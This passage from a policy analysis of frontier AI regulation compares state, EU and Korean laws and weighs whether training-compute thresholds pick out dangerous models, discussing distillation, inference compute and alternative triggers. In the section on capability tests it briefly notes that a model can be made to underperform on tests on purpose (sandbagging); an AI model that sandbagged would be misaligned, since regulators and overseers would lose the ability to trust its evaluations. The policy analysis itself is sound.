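California can also use its general laws, as it did in November when the attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Claims such as public nuisance do not depend on a compute threshold, and SB 53's penalty limit does not apply to them. But the state has to prove its case in court, which may take years.

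New York is already registering developers, which gives officials a list of the companies they supervise. Without that list, officials may not notice a developer that sends them nothing because it wrongly believes it is below the threshold. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she announced penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, along with a new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

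Illinois will go further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. In California, an official can compare a company's framework with its reports, but the company writes both. An auditor with access to internal records could check whether the company ran the tests it describes. How much an auditor can learn will depend on which records they can see and who chooses them. A developer that can replace a strict auditor with a lenient one will be tempted to do so, which is a familiar problem in financial auditing.

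### Protection for employees who report a danger

Employees often know about a broken promise long before any regulator does. California protects these employees in two ways, and Kodama and Chen explain who qualifies for each.

Staff in California whose job includes assessing or managing risk may report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no rule. They may report it to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a supervisor or a colleague with the power to investigate, but the list of recipients does not include journalists.

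Every other employee in California is protected when reporting a violation of the law, such as a breach of the company's published framework. This protection does not cover an engineer outside the risk team who sees something dangerous that the framework does not forbid.

In the EU, people who work with model providers can report confidentially to the AI Office through an online tool. Legal protection against retaliation began only in August 2026, as Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* noted when the tool launched. According to Kodama and Chen, this protection covers employees whose contracts are governed by EU law.

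Many of the engineers who build frontier models work in California under American contracts. If one of them tells EU regulators that her employer has broken the AI Act, EU whistleblower protection probably does not cover her contract, and California's whistleblower rules concern violations of American law or catastrophic danger. Her best protection may be the Code of Practice, but only if her employer has signed it. Signatories promise not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks.

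### Could federal law override the states?

As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides the Californian, New York or Illinois laws, but President Trump's administration has tried other means of overriding them. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement that would treat some state AI laws as pre-empted (overridden by federal law). The privacy group EPIC contends that the agency lacks this power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

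The main bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, covers only developers that train models above 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). As introduced in July, the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the state laws.

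The November elections changed the bill's prospects. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, is rewriting it to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes.

Under that version, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline if the federal one were longer. It would be harder to compare a federal law that required confidential audits with a California law that required public reports but no audits, and lawyers could argue for years about which was more protective.

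Industry wants a single national standard. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, argued at a debate on 1 December that differing state rules are especially costly for small businesses. This argument is weak for laws with a threshold of 10^26 operations, which few small businesses will reach. At the same debate, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to a clause that would block state laws for three years, because AI could change greatly in that time.

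The new Congress meets in January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any federal law uncertain. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so Democrats need some Republican support. They are also far short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. Developers should therefore plan for the state laws to remain in force through 2027.

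### Does Korea's fine matter?

In *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, an opinion piece on the 2025 draft decree, privacy lawyer Kyoungsic Min argued that the Korean fine is too small to be a serious deterrent. He called the Act largely an empty shell and said that only privacy law had real force.

Korean privacy law allows much larger fines. In June 2026, the privacy regulator fined the online retailer Coupang 624.6 billion won for leaking the data of 37.55 million people, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea raises data breach fines to 10% of revenue*. That is more than 20,000 times the maximum under the AI Basic Act. The limit for the worst privacy violations has since risen to 10% of total revenue, or $2 billion for the developer in the table. Korea is willing to impose large fines on technology companies, but privacy law would not help if a model gave someone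 instructions for a biological weapon and leaked no personal data.

The government argues that companies need guidance before punishment. *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026) reports that the government's help desk had received 461 online enquiries by September, 212 of them about transparency duties such as labelling AI output. Many businesses plainly did not know what the Act required. Bae Kyung-hoon, the deputy prime minister and science minister, said in September that Korea was in no position to slow its AI development.

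*AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* (심, 2026) reports that an Amazon Web Services policy head said it was right to offer guidance before enforcement, and that he often cites Korea to other governments. Amazon would benefit from light enforcement, so his praise is weak evidence that the approach works. Offering guidance first still makes sense for a small firm that has never had to label a chatbot's output.

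The need for guidance is a much less convincing reason for low fines under Article 32. The few developers above 10^26 FLOP have lawyers and safety teams, and most of them already follow the EU's Code. The need for guidance also justifies only a delay, not keeping the maximum fine at $20,000 once companies have had time to learn the rules.

Suppose a developer cares only about money and could save $10 million by skipping legally required evaluations. The EU's maximum fine would deter it as long as the chance of paying was above 1 in 60. A single Californian penalty of $1 million would not deter it even if the penalty were certain, and neither would the Korean fine, which is 1/500 of the amount saved.

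A developer that defies a safety order could also lose customers. If it earns $400 million a year in Korea and loses 1% of that because customers learn of its defiance, the loss is $4 million, or 200 times the fine. Banks and public bodies might be especially reluctant to buy from it. But this risk deters a developer only if customers would find out. A company that quietly skipped its assessments and obeyed the first order would have little bad publicity to fear unless the ministry published its orders.

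Losing access to the market would be a stronger threat. If the same developer earned a fifth of its turnover in the EU, a one-month ban would cost it about $330 million in sales. Korea's ministry can order a company to suspend a violation, but the stated penalty for ignoring that order is the same 30 million won. Most large companies would probably obey anyway, because they want good relations with the government. The ministry therefore relies mainly on goodwill, which is likely to be weakest when obeying an order would cost a company far more than the fine.

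## Does training compute pick out the dangerous models?

Whether a company has duties under these laws, and faces their fines, depends largely on how many operations it used to train a model. If that total is a poor guide to danger, officials will spend their time on the wrong models. A threshold can miss a dangerous model that took little compute to train, or catch a harmless one that took a lot. Lowering the threshold makes the first error less common and the second more common, so the right response to an objection depends on which error it identifies.

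### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue that more training compute correlates with lower loss, lower loss with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. Capability increases risk in two ways. A model that can find security flaws in software can find them for criminals as well as for security teams. A more capable model also attracts more users, who rely on it for more important work, so its failures do more harm.

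Heim and Koessler admit that every step in the chain from training compute to risk is an imperfect correlation. On a few tasks, larger models have done worse than smaller ones, though on some of these the usual pattern returned at still larger sizes. More capable models may also make fewer mistakes and be harder to trick, which lowers risk, and Heim and Koessler say nobody has the data to tell whether this outweighs the risk that greater capability adds. If each of the three correlations in the chain were 0.8, and compute affected risk only through this chain, the correlation between compute and risk would be about 0.5, and compute would account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk.

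The rest of Heim and Koessler's case is practical. Compute is easy to measure, a developer can estimate it before training, a cloud company can check it, and a high threshold spares small developers. They know of no other measure with all these advantages, so they call compute the best first filter available. The filter is meant to show regulators what companies are building and to make the companies study their own models. Heim and Koessler already accept that compute is an imperfect measure of risk, so to refute their claim, a critic would have to show that the filter makes too many errors to be worth having.

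### How well does compute predict ability?

The most detailed measurement comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated each model's training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. They then used a regression to separate the differences in score into the effects of compute, progress shared by the whole field, lasting advantages of particular developers, and factors specific to one model.

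Across all 809 models, compute accounted for 32% of the variation in scores. Among 122 models from ten major developers, it accounted for 45%. On average, using ten times as much compute would raise a score of 30% to about 49%. This effect is substantial but leaves room for many exceptions. Even within one company, and after allowing for release dates, models at the 10th percentile of efficiency needed 41 times as much compute as models at the 90th to reach the same score. If the less efficient model took 10^26 FLOP to train, the other could match it with 2.4 × 10^24. That is below the EU's threshold for systemic-risk models and the higher thresholds in Korea, California and New York.

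Training compute explains performance much better at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues compared the best model from the first part of their study period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best from the last part, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30% to 85%, and estimated training compute rose nearly 5,000-fold. By their calculation, the extra compute was enough to explain the whole improvement.

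This finding calls for some caution because it rests on two models, and the compute figure for GPT-4.5 is an outsider's estimate. That figure, about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, is almost nine times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3, which came out in the same month. Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the outsider's estimates and still found that compute was the main driver of progress at the frontier. But compute seems to improve models less at larger scales. In the larger half of the major developers' models, a tenfold increase in compute had less than half the effect it had in the smaller half. At that lower rate, the 5,000-fold increase would explain about 70% of the improvement.

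The study also leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. When Mertens and colleagues included ten of them, compute explained less of the progress at the frontier, though still more than any other factor. Reasoning models have since become the norm among leading developers, so the study mostly describes an earlier generation of models.

A general test is also a weak substitute for a test of dangerous abilities. In the researchers' second analysis, which used difficult mathematics problems, the gap in efficiency between the 90th and 10th percentiles was 186-fold, compared with 41-fold in the first, perhaps because some developers had trained their models specially for mathematics. Developers can train models specially for hacking too, so compute may predict hacking ability less well than it predicts general knowledge.

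A regulator can therefore expect the next leading model to come from a company with a lot of compute, but should not rely on compute to rank the hundreds of models behind it.

### Can a small model be dangerous?

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) calls existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Much of Hooker's evidence concerns small models that beat large ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. On a public leaderboard, the best scores by models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Hooker attributes such gains to cleaner data, better fine-tuning and other methods that add little training compute.

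However, she compares the models by size, while the laws set their thresholds in training operations. A small model can take a lot of compute to train if its developer uses enough text. For example, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, the same as training one with 180 billion parameters on about 670 billion tokens. A small model that beats a large one may therefore have used as much compute, or more.

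Hooker's examples also come from well below the frontier, where Mertens and colleagues find the biggest differences in efficiency. She notes that no model in use at the time had reached 10^26 operations. Transformer's opinion piece *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* acknowledges that small models sometimes beat larger ones. Hooker's examples are compatible with its argument that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers will probably appear in them first.

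Specialised models are a more serious problem. According to Heim and Koessler, biological tools such as protein-structure predictors generally take about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models. The quality of their data matters more, and researchers have done little work on whether scaling laws hold for them. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether a compute threshold makes sense in biology.

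The lower threshold for biological models in Executive Order 14110 seems poorly matched to danger. It applied to models trained mostly on biological sequence data with more than 10^23 operations. Hooker reports that the protein model xTrimoPGLM exceeded this limit sixfold without seeming much more dangerous than its predecessors. Galactica 120B could also work with biological sequences, the kind of ability the threshold was meant to find, but the lower limit probably did not apply to it because most of its training data was something else. A developer could have used the same exemption deliberately by keeping biological data below half of the total.

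Governor Gavin Newsom made a similar argument in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), warning that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than those the California bill covered, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) also quotes his objection that the bill imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large system, without considering whether anyone used the system in a high-risk setting.

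Newsom signed SB 53 a year after vetoing SB 1047, although both bills used a threshold of 10^26 operations. The two decisions are easier to reconcile if a crude measure like training compute can justify light duties but not heavy ones. SB 1047 would have prohibited some releases, whereas SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish and report.

Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) expands on the point that a model's risk depends on where it is used. It compares judging a model by its compute to judging electricity by its wattage, without considering whether the current runs through a refrigerator or a dangling live wire. A model that searches a historical archive can do much less harm than a similar one that summarises hospital patients' notes. Cohere is a model developer, and Hooker led its research arm at the time, so the two documents are not independent. Several of the small models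 she praises are Cohere's own.

The argument about settings is correct, but it mainly supports separate rules for risky uses, as the EU and Korea have. It doesn't help a regulator decide which new general-purpose model to examine before anyone uses it.

Cohere also contrasts compute with the birth weight below which hospitals treat a newborn as at risk, which it sees as having a clear and direct link to harm. But the comparison helps the case for compute thresholds, because weight is a sensible way to decide which babies need a closer look even though many small babies are healthy and some heavier ones are ill.

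### Better algorithms need less compute

Suppose that a dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP to reach today, and that better methods triple training efficiency every year. A developer could reach the same ability with about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two. By then, the developer would be far below the thresholds in Korea, California and New York, and barely above the EU's. About five weeks later, it could be below the EU's as well.

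*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls rising training efficiency the most widely discussed structural threat to rules based on compute. How soon it matters depends on the yearly gain, and estimates vary widely. Mertens and colleagues found that progress shared by the whole field made training 7.5 times more efficient between the first and last parts of the period they studied. That is roughly 3.5 times a year, measured between the midpoints of those two parts.

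*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses one family of models to estimate how much ability increases with training compute, then attributes any further improvement to better methods. The result depends heavily on which family is used, because a lower estimate of the effect of compute means attributing more of the improvement to methods.

| Basis of the estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Compute after two years for an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today |
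|---|---|---|
| The example above | 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Mertens and colleagues, annualised | About 3.5 times | About 8 × 10^24 |
| *A Rosetta Stone*, using Llama 2 | 4 times | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| *A Rosetta Stone*, using Llama 3.1 | 20 or 30 times, depending on the method | 2.5 × 10^23 or 1.1 × 10^23 |

The margins of error are also wide. One of the two Llama 2 estimates has a 95% interval of 1 to 10, where 1 would mean no progress. The rate of progress may differ between large and small training runs, so a gain measured on small models may not apply at 10^26.

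This objection concerns dangerous models that the threshold misses, and their number grows each year the threshold stays the same. Lowering the threshold as fast as training becomes more efficient would keep it at the same level of ability, but would also bring in start-ups and universities. Heim and Koessler acknowledge this dilemma, but add that the threshold may not have to fall that fast, because society can adapt. If software companies use AI to repair their products, a model that could break into most networks in 2026 might break into few in 2029.

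The EU's AI Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when algorithmic improvements or "increased hardware efficiency" make it necessary. Heim and Koessler point out that these reasons are very different, because better algorithms change what a model trained with 10^25 FLOP can do, while cheaper chips change only who can afford to train it.

A stronger argument for the threshold is that large developers use the better methods too. In the example, a company with 10^26 FLOP reaches the dangerous ability two years before a company with 1.1 × 10^25. Officials can use those two years to study the ability and prepare for its spread. But if efficiency grew thirtyfold a year, the compute needed would fall from 10^26 to 10^25 in about eight months. Early warning is also useful only if there is a defence to prepare. A fixed threshold can catch the first model with a new dangerous ability,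 but it will eventually miss later models that reach the same ability with less compute.

### More computation at the time of use

A trained model uses computation, called inference compute, to produce each answer. Using more of it can improve the answer, because the model can write out a long chain of reasoning or make many attempts and keep the best. If a model breaks into a test network on 2% of its attempts, 100 independent attempts give it an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Inference compute does not count toward a training threshold.

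Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate how far a developer can substitute inference compute for training compute. Using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute than usual typically makes up for using about 100 times less training compute. Ability then levels off, except in mathematics and programming, where 100,000 to a million times more inference compute can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold difference in training compute.

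Mathematics and programming are probably exceptions because answers in these fields are often easy to check. A hacker knows at once which of 1,000 attack programs worked, while someone with 1,000 recipes for a biological weapon would have to test them in a laboratory. The objection is therefore more worrying for cyberattacks than for biological weapons.

Pistillo and Villalobos would add the excess inference compute to the training total, converted into the training compute that it replaces. They take a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, which would normally use about 10^11 FLOP per request. If the developer used 1,000 times more, or 10^14, the law would treat the model as if its training had taken 10^26. (Their own example has 10^15, which is 10,000 times more, though they count it as 1,000.)

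This remedy would be hard to enforce. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that whether a model crossed such a threshold would depend on how people used it. A developer may not know how many attempts each customer makes, and cannot know this for a model that anyone can download. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that officials would also have to watch hundreds of models above 10^23 FLOP, and more above 10^22.

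According to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, an older model given 100,000 times more inference compute might waste most of it, because getting past the point where its ability levels off takes substantial research.

Cost is another limit, but it doesn't restrain everyone. If an answer costs one cent, a thousandfold increase brings it to $10. A chatbot company that gives 10 million answers a day would then pay $100 million a day instead of $100,000. A criminal who needs only one successful attack would gladly pay $10, so cost is least likely to stop the people lawmakers worry about most.

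Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that a threshold should count only pre-training compute, since scaling laws describe pre-training and fine-tuning usually adds only about 1%. This advice is now outdated because developers use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason at length, which can take much more compute than the fine-tuning of 2024. California's law explicitly counts this training, and the EU and Korean rules appear to as well. The laws don't count the compute a model uses to reason after it has been trained.

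Heim and Koessler suggest setting the threshold about ten times lower as a safety margin for later improvements to a model. They cite an estimate that better fine-tuning, prompting and similar methods can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. By that reasoning, a regulator worried about abilities that appear at 10^26 FLOP should set the threshold at 10^25.

### Building on an existing model

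A developer can also use less training compute by starting from an existing model. Pistillo and Villalobos worry that companies could use such methods to stay below a threshold, and they propose a remedy for each method.

| Method | What the developer does | Estimated saving in compute | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy fine-tuning | Trains a finished model much further | None, but a law that ignores fine-tuning misses part of the total | Count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original compute |
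| Reuse, including distillation | Trains a new model with the help of an older one | Up to about tenfold | Cover the new model if the older one is above the threshold, or use a threshold ten times lower |
| Expansion | Adds untrained parameters to a trained model and continues training | 20% to 76% | Lower the threshold to about a half or a fifth |

Their figure of 15% for fine-tuning comes from a scaling law. Loss varies by about 1% by chance, so they treat a 2% fall as the smallest convincing sign of improvement. Under the scaling law, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.15. A 2% fall therefore requires multiplying compute by 0.98^(−1/0.15), or 1.144, an increase of 14.4%.

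Pistillo and Villalobos worried that Executive Order 14110 did not specify whether fine-tuning counted toward its compute threshold. Korea, the EU and California all count it, so that gap has largely closed. Under the European Commission's rule, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. That threshold is more than twice as high as the one Pistillo and Villalobos suggest, so by their reasoning a company could noticeably improve a model's general ability without becoming its provider.

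Distillation is harder to deal with. The tenfold saving is a rough figure, partly because some of the examples behind it are measured in model size instead of training compute. Of the examples measured in compute, the best distilled models in one set of experiments matched ordinary ones with 60% less, while the MiniMA model needed a fiftieth of the compute its teacher did.

Distillation also complicates the evidence on efficiency. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute needed for a modest MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold among major developers. The last model in that comparison, Nvidia's Minitron 4B, was made by cutting down a larger model and retraining it to imitate the original. Its compute figure appears to cover only the retraining, so some of the apparent progress in algorithms may be compute already spent on the larger model.

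Pistillo and Villalobos describe a company that trains a powerful teacher model, never sells it, and uses it to produce a smaller model for the market. Suppose the teacher took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and the student took 3 × 10^25, and the two are about equally capable. In California, training the teacher is enough to make the company a frontier developer. In the EU, the student is above the threshold on its own. Korea has the simplest compute rule of the three, but also the widest gap. The company might have no duties there for the teacher, because it never offered it to anyone, or for the student, because its training compute is below the threshold.

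Covering every student of a large teacher would close the gap, but it would also cover many harmless models, such as a tiny one that a developer might train from its best model to suggest the next word on a phone keyboard. A threshold ten times lower for distilled models would exempt the keyboard model and still cover the powerful student. But it is hard to find out who has used distillation, especially when a company copies a competitor's model by collecting its answers. A team of only six people built Orca, a model that learned from the outputs of GPT-4 and ChatGPT.

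A distilled model is rarely the first with a dangerous ability, since its teacher usually had the ability already. If the law covers the teacher, officials can learn about the danger before the distilled models spread. This argument fails when the company keeps the teacher for internal use and the law doesn't cover it. It also fails for some other kinds of reuse, in which the new model surpasses the old one.

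Expansion, which grows a large model from a smaller one, saves less compute. In one comparison, expanded models reached the same performance with about half the usual compute. At that rate, a developer could match an ordinary 10^26 FLOP model with about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The smaller model accounted for only about 1% of the total, so the finished model would fall below a 10^26 threshold even if the law counted every stage of training. Savings vary so widely between methods that a special threshold for them would be difficult to set. A threshold of 5 × 10^25 would be too high for the most efficient methods, and one of 2 × 10^25 would be too low for most of the others.

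### When the newer model uses less

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. Epoch AI judged that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5, although it was the more capable model. A threshold between the two totals would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5.

This is the most awkward case for defenders of compute as a measure because it comes from the frontier, where compute is supposed to work best. It contradicts Transformer's claim that the leading models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. It also fits the finding by Mertens and colleagues that GPT-4.5 scored lower than expected for its estimated compute, though part of that gap may be due to an overestimate of the compute.

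Ranking the leading models wrongly matters less in practice than it seems to, because a threshold only has to separate them from the rest. Both models were probably above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Whether they were above 10^26 is less certain because OpenAI has not published total training compute for either. If GPT-5 had taken 9 × 10^25 FLOP, for example, Korea's Article 32 could not have applied to it, however capable it was.

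Epoch AI expected the decline in training compute to be temporary and OpenAI's next generation of models to use more. There is no public compute figure for GPT-6 Astra, so nobody outside OpenAI can check that prediction yet. Heim and Koessler thought it unlikely that improvements after pre-training would let a model catch up with others trained with orders of magnitude more compute. GPT-5 doesn't disprove that, but it shows that smaller differences in compute can be misleading about capability.

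### How many harmless models would a threshold catch?

Most of these objections are about dangerous models that the threshold misses. The threshold can also catch harmless models, a problem that gets less attention but will become more common as training runs grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. It warns that the number added each year is growing, which could strain regulators and burden more developers.

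Some models will exceed the threshold for reasons unrelated to danger. Hooker notes that a model needs more compute for each additional language it covers. A developer that adds 50 languages to a translation model might cross the threshold without making the model any better at hacking.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose the median forecast is right and ten of the world's models in 2028 are dangerous. Eight were trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, one with between 10^25 and 10^26, and one, a small biological model, with less than 10^25.

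| Threshold | Models caught | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models caught | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 81 | 8 | 73 | 2 |
| 10^25 | 165 | 9 | 156 | 1 |

With the lower threshold, companies would have to assess 84 more models for officials to find one additional dangerous model. At $5 million per assessment, that would cost $420 million. This would be worth paying if the dangerous model could cause a multibillion-dollar cyberattack and the assessment had a good chance of preventing it, but not if the assessment changed nothing. Neither threshold would cover the biological model.

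No one knows how many models are dangerous or how they are distributed. Hooker complains that no government has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over a higher or lower number, and she is right that researchers are poor at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale. But given the same uncertainty, Heim and Koessler would use the threshold to find out which models are dangerous, and raise it if those just above it turn out to be safe.

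A fixed threshold becomes less accurate over time. As compute gets cheaper, the threshold covers a growing number of harmless models, and as algorithms improve, it misses a growing number of dangerous ones. Moving the threshold can correct only one of these errors at a time.

The harm from covering a safe model depends mostly on what its developer has to do. If developers only had to prepare and send a $50,000 notification for each of the 84 extra models, the total would be $4.2 million, a hundredth of the cost of full assessments.

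## What could replace or supplement the compute trigger?

A good trigger for safety duties would track risk, be known before a model can do harm, be easy for outsiders to verify and be hard to game. No measure has all four qualities. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what ought to attract scrutiny and what someone can measure. The table shows Heim and Koessler's rough first ratings for five of the measures they assessed.

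| Measure | Tracks risk | When it is known | Outsiders can verify it | Hard to game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | Before training | High | High |
| Capability tests | Medium to high | After training, before release | Medium | Low to medium |
| Effective compute | Medium to high | After training, before release | Medium | Medium |
| Risk estimates | High | Before training | Medium | Medium |
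| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | Sometimes before release | Medium | High |

Compute seems harder to verify than its high rating suggests. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that no existing regime has an independent technical way to confirm a reported compute total or to check that a developer has disclosed all its relevant training runs.

A hard case helps to compare the alternatives. A firm of ten people collects millions of answers from a large company's model, which took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and uses them to train a small general-purpose model (distillation). This takes 5 × 10^24 FLOP, including the compute used to generate the answers, and costs about $3.5 million at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices. The small model is almost as good at hacking as the large one, but the compute used to make it is below every threshold now in force.

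### Measured capability

Under a capability trigger, duties begin when tests show that a model can do something dangerous. The leading developers already use this approach voluntarily. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have frameworks that call for stronger security and tighter release controls when a model has certain capabilities.

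In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado proposes that Congress tell the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to define frontier models by their dangerous capabilities and keep the definition up to date. Her best argument is that two equally capable models can now face different rules because one took less compute to train.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, object that a trigger based on test results would give developers a reason not to test, since a bad result would bring legal duties. This matters because the public depends on developers for much of what it knows about these dangers. Heim and Koessler add that a company can pick lenient tests or make its model underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Even honest testers can miss an ability. If a model succeeds at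 a task on 1% of its attempts, there is a 37% chance that 100 attempts will all fail.

A good test would catch the distilled model, because it would measure what the model can do, regardless of how it was made. But the firm would have no duty to test until a test had shown a dangerous result, so it could avoid the duty by not testing. A legislature would have to use some other measure to decide who must test, or pay officials to test the models.

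### Effective compute

Effective compute is the amount of compute a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with the methods of an earlier reference date:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain since the reference date

A law could set its threshold in effective compute, which multiplies the compute used to train a model by the gain in the efficiency of training methods since a fixed date. If methods are six times as efficient as they were on that date, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP has an effective compute of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The law could then keep its threshold at 10^26 FLOP and still cover the same level of ability as methods improve.

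Heim and Koessler call effective compute highly promising. They imagine it becoming the "GDP per capita" of AI performance, calculated from an agreed basket of benchmarks. But they advise regulators not to use it yet, because researchers have not agreed which performance metric to use or when to measure it. The estimates of efficiency gains given earlier also vary too widely. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP two years after the reference date would have an effective compute of 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP if efficiency grew 4 times a year, but 4 × 10^27 FLOP if it grew 20 times a year.

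The same uncertainty affects the distilled model. An official who multiplied its 5 × 10^24 FLOP by a general gain of four would get 2 × 10^25 and would not apply the duties. Yet a test of its hacking ability would show that it nearly matched a model trained with 60 times as much compute. Only the test would lead the official to the right decision, so the regulator might as well use the test result directly.

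### Estimates of risk

A law could also set its trigger at an amount of expected harm, such as $100 million a year. Heim and Koessler call risk estimates "the ideal, but still highly immature" measure for deciding whether a model needs safeguards. General-purpose AI has little accident history and could cause harm in many ways, so estimates rely on expert judgement and may miss an important scenario. Heim and Koessler would let these estimates inform decisions but not determine them.

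In the invented cyberattack example earlier, the model added $60 million of damage a year if its safeguards stopped 98% of criminals, and $300 million if they stopped 90%. With a trigger of $100 million, the company's duties would depend on a percentage that it could not know in advance and would be tempted to overstate.

An honest estimate for the distilled model could be far higher than for the original. Suppose the firm publishes the parameters, so that no safeguards remain, and the model hacks as well as the one in that example. All 500 criminals would get help and would succeed 200 times instead of 50, adding $3 billion of damage a year. The measure works well here, but a ten-person firm is unlikely to make the calculation unless a law requires it, and the law would again need some other way to determine which firms must make it.

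### The developer's revenue or spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead of the model. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

They argue that many dangers do not come from a single model. A developer might guard an algorithmic secret so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds powerful models. It might hire a saboteur, or run hundreds of small models together that are as dangerous as one large one. They compare AI companies to banks, where a failure in the firm's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. Drugs, by contrast, seldom become more dangerous after they leave the factory, so regulators can approve them one at a time.

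This approach would also avoid disputes about when a modified model counts as new. A developer would report regularly on any major new capabilities in its systems and on any decision likely to increase capability substantially, whether it called the result a new model or an update.

Spending does well on three of the four tests. Companies budget for it in advance, auditors already check accounts, and there are established ways to deal with evasion. A developer might split its spending among subsidiaries, but US banking law has criteria for treating companies under common control as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such attempts to be obvious because there are so few companies at the frontier. Revenue is just as easy to check, but it misses start-ups that have not sold anything yet.

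Ball and Ramakrishnan's rule is weak at tracking risk. They concede that it may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to developers well behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer for that. The firm with the distilled model spent only about 0.35% of the $1 billion that triggers the rule, so it would have no duties. If the large company had distilled the model itself, the rule would have covered it without anyone having to trace the small model's origins.

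### The number of users

A fault in a product with 100 million users can do much more damage than the same fault in one with a thousand. The EU already applies this reasoning to online platforms. Since July 2026, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*, the AI Office has also supervised AI systems built into very large platforms and search engines, so the number of users already helps determine who oversees some AI products.

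Heim and Koessler rate user numbers as easy to measure, but *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) warns that usage statistics may be hard to obtain. Both can be right, because a company that runs a chatbot can count its accounts, while nobody knows how many people run a downloaded model.

User numbers are a poor measure of misuse risk and don't measure danger before release at all. The main model in the Hugging Face intrusion was a prototype with no customers. The distilled model would have no users on its first day, and 500 criminals would be enough to cause the $3 billion of damage. A user threshold is much better suited to accidents and to a chatbot's effects on the public than to weapons or cyberattacks.

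### Designation by a regulator

A regulator can also designate individual models after weighing several measures, as the European Commission can using the criteria in Annex XIII of the EU's AI Act. The main argument for designation is that it can cover a dangerous model that no formula covers. The Commission could designate the distilled model if it judged the model's capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. But it would have to hear about the model first, and if the firm had already published the parameters, designation would not recall the copies.

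Developers may object that they cannot predict which models officials will designate. The advocacy group ARI claims in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". If that is true, American developers face the disadvantages of designation without a published list like the EU's.

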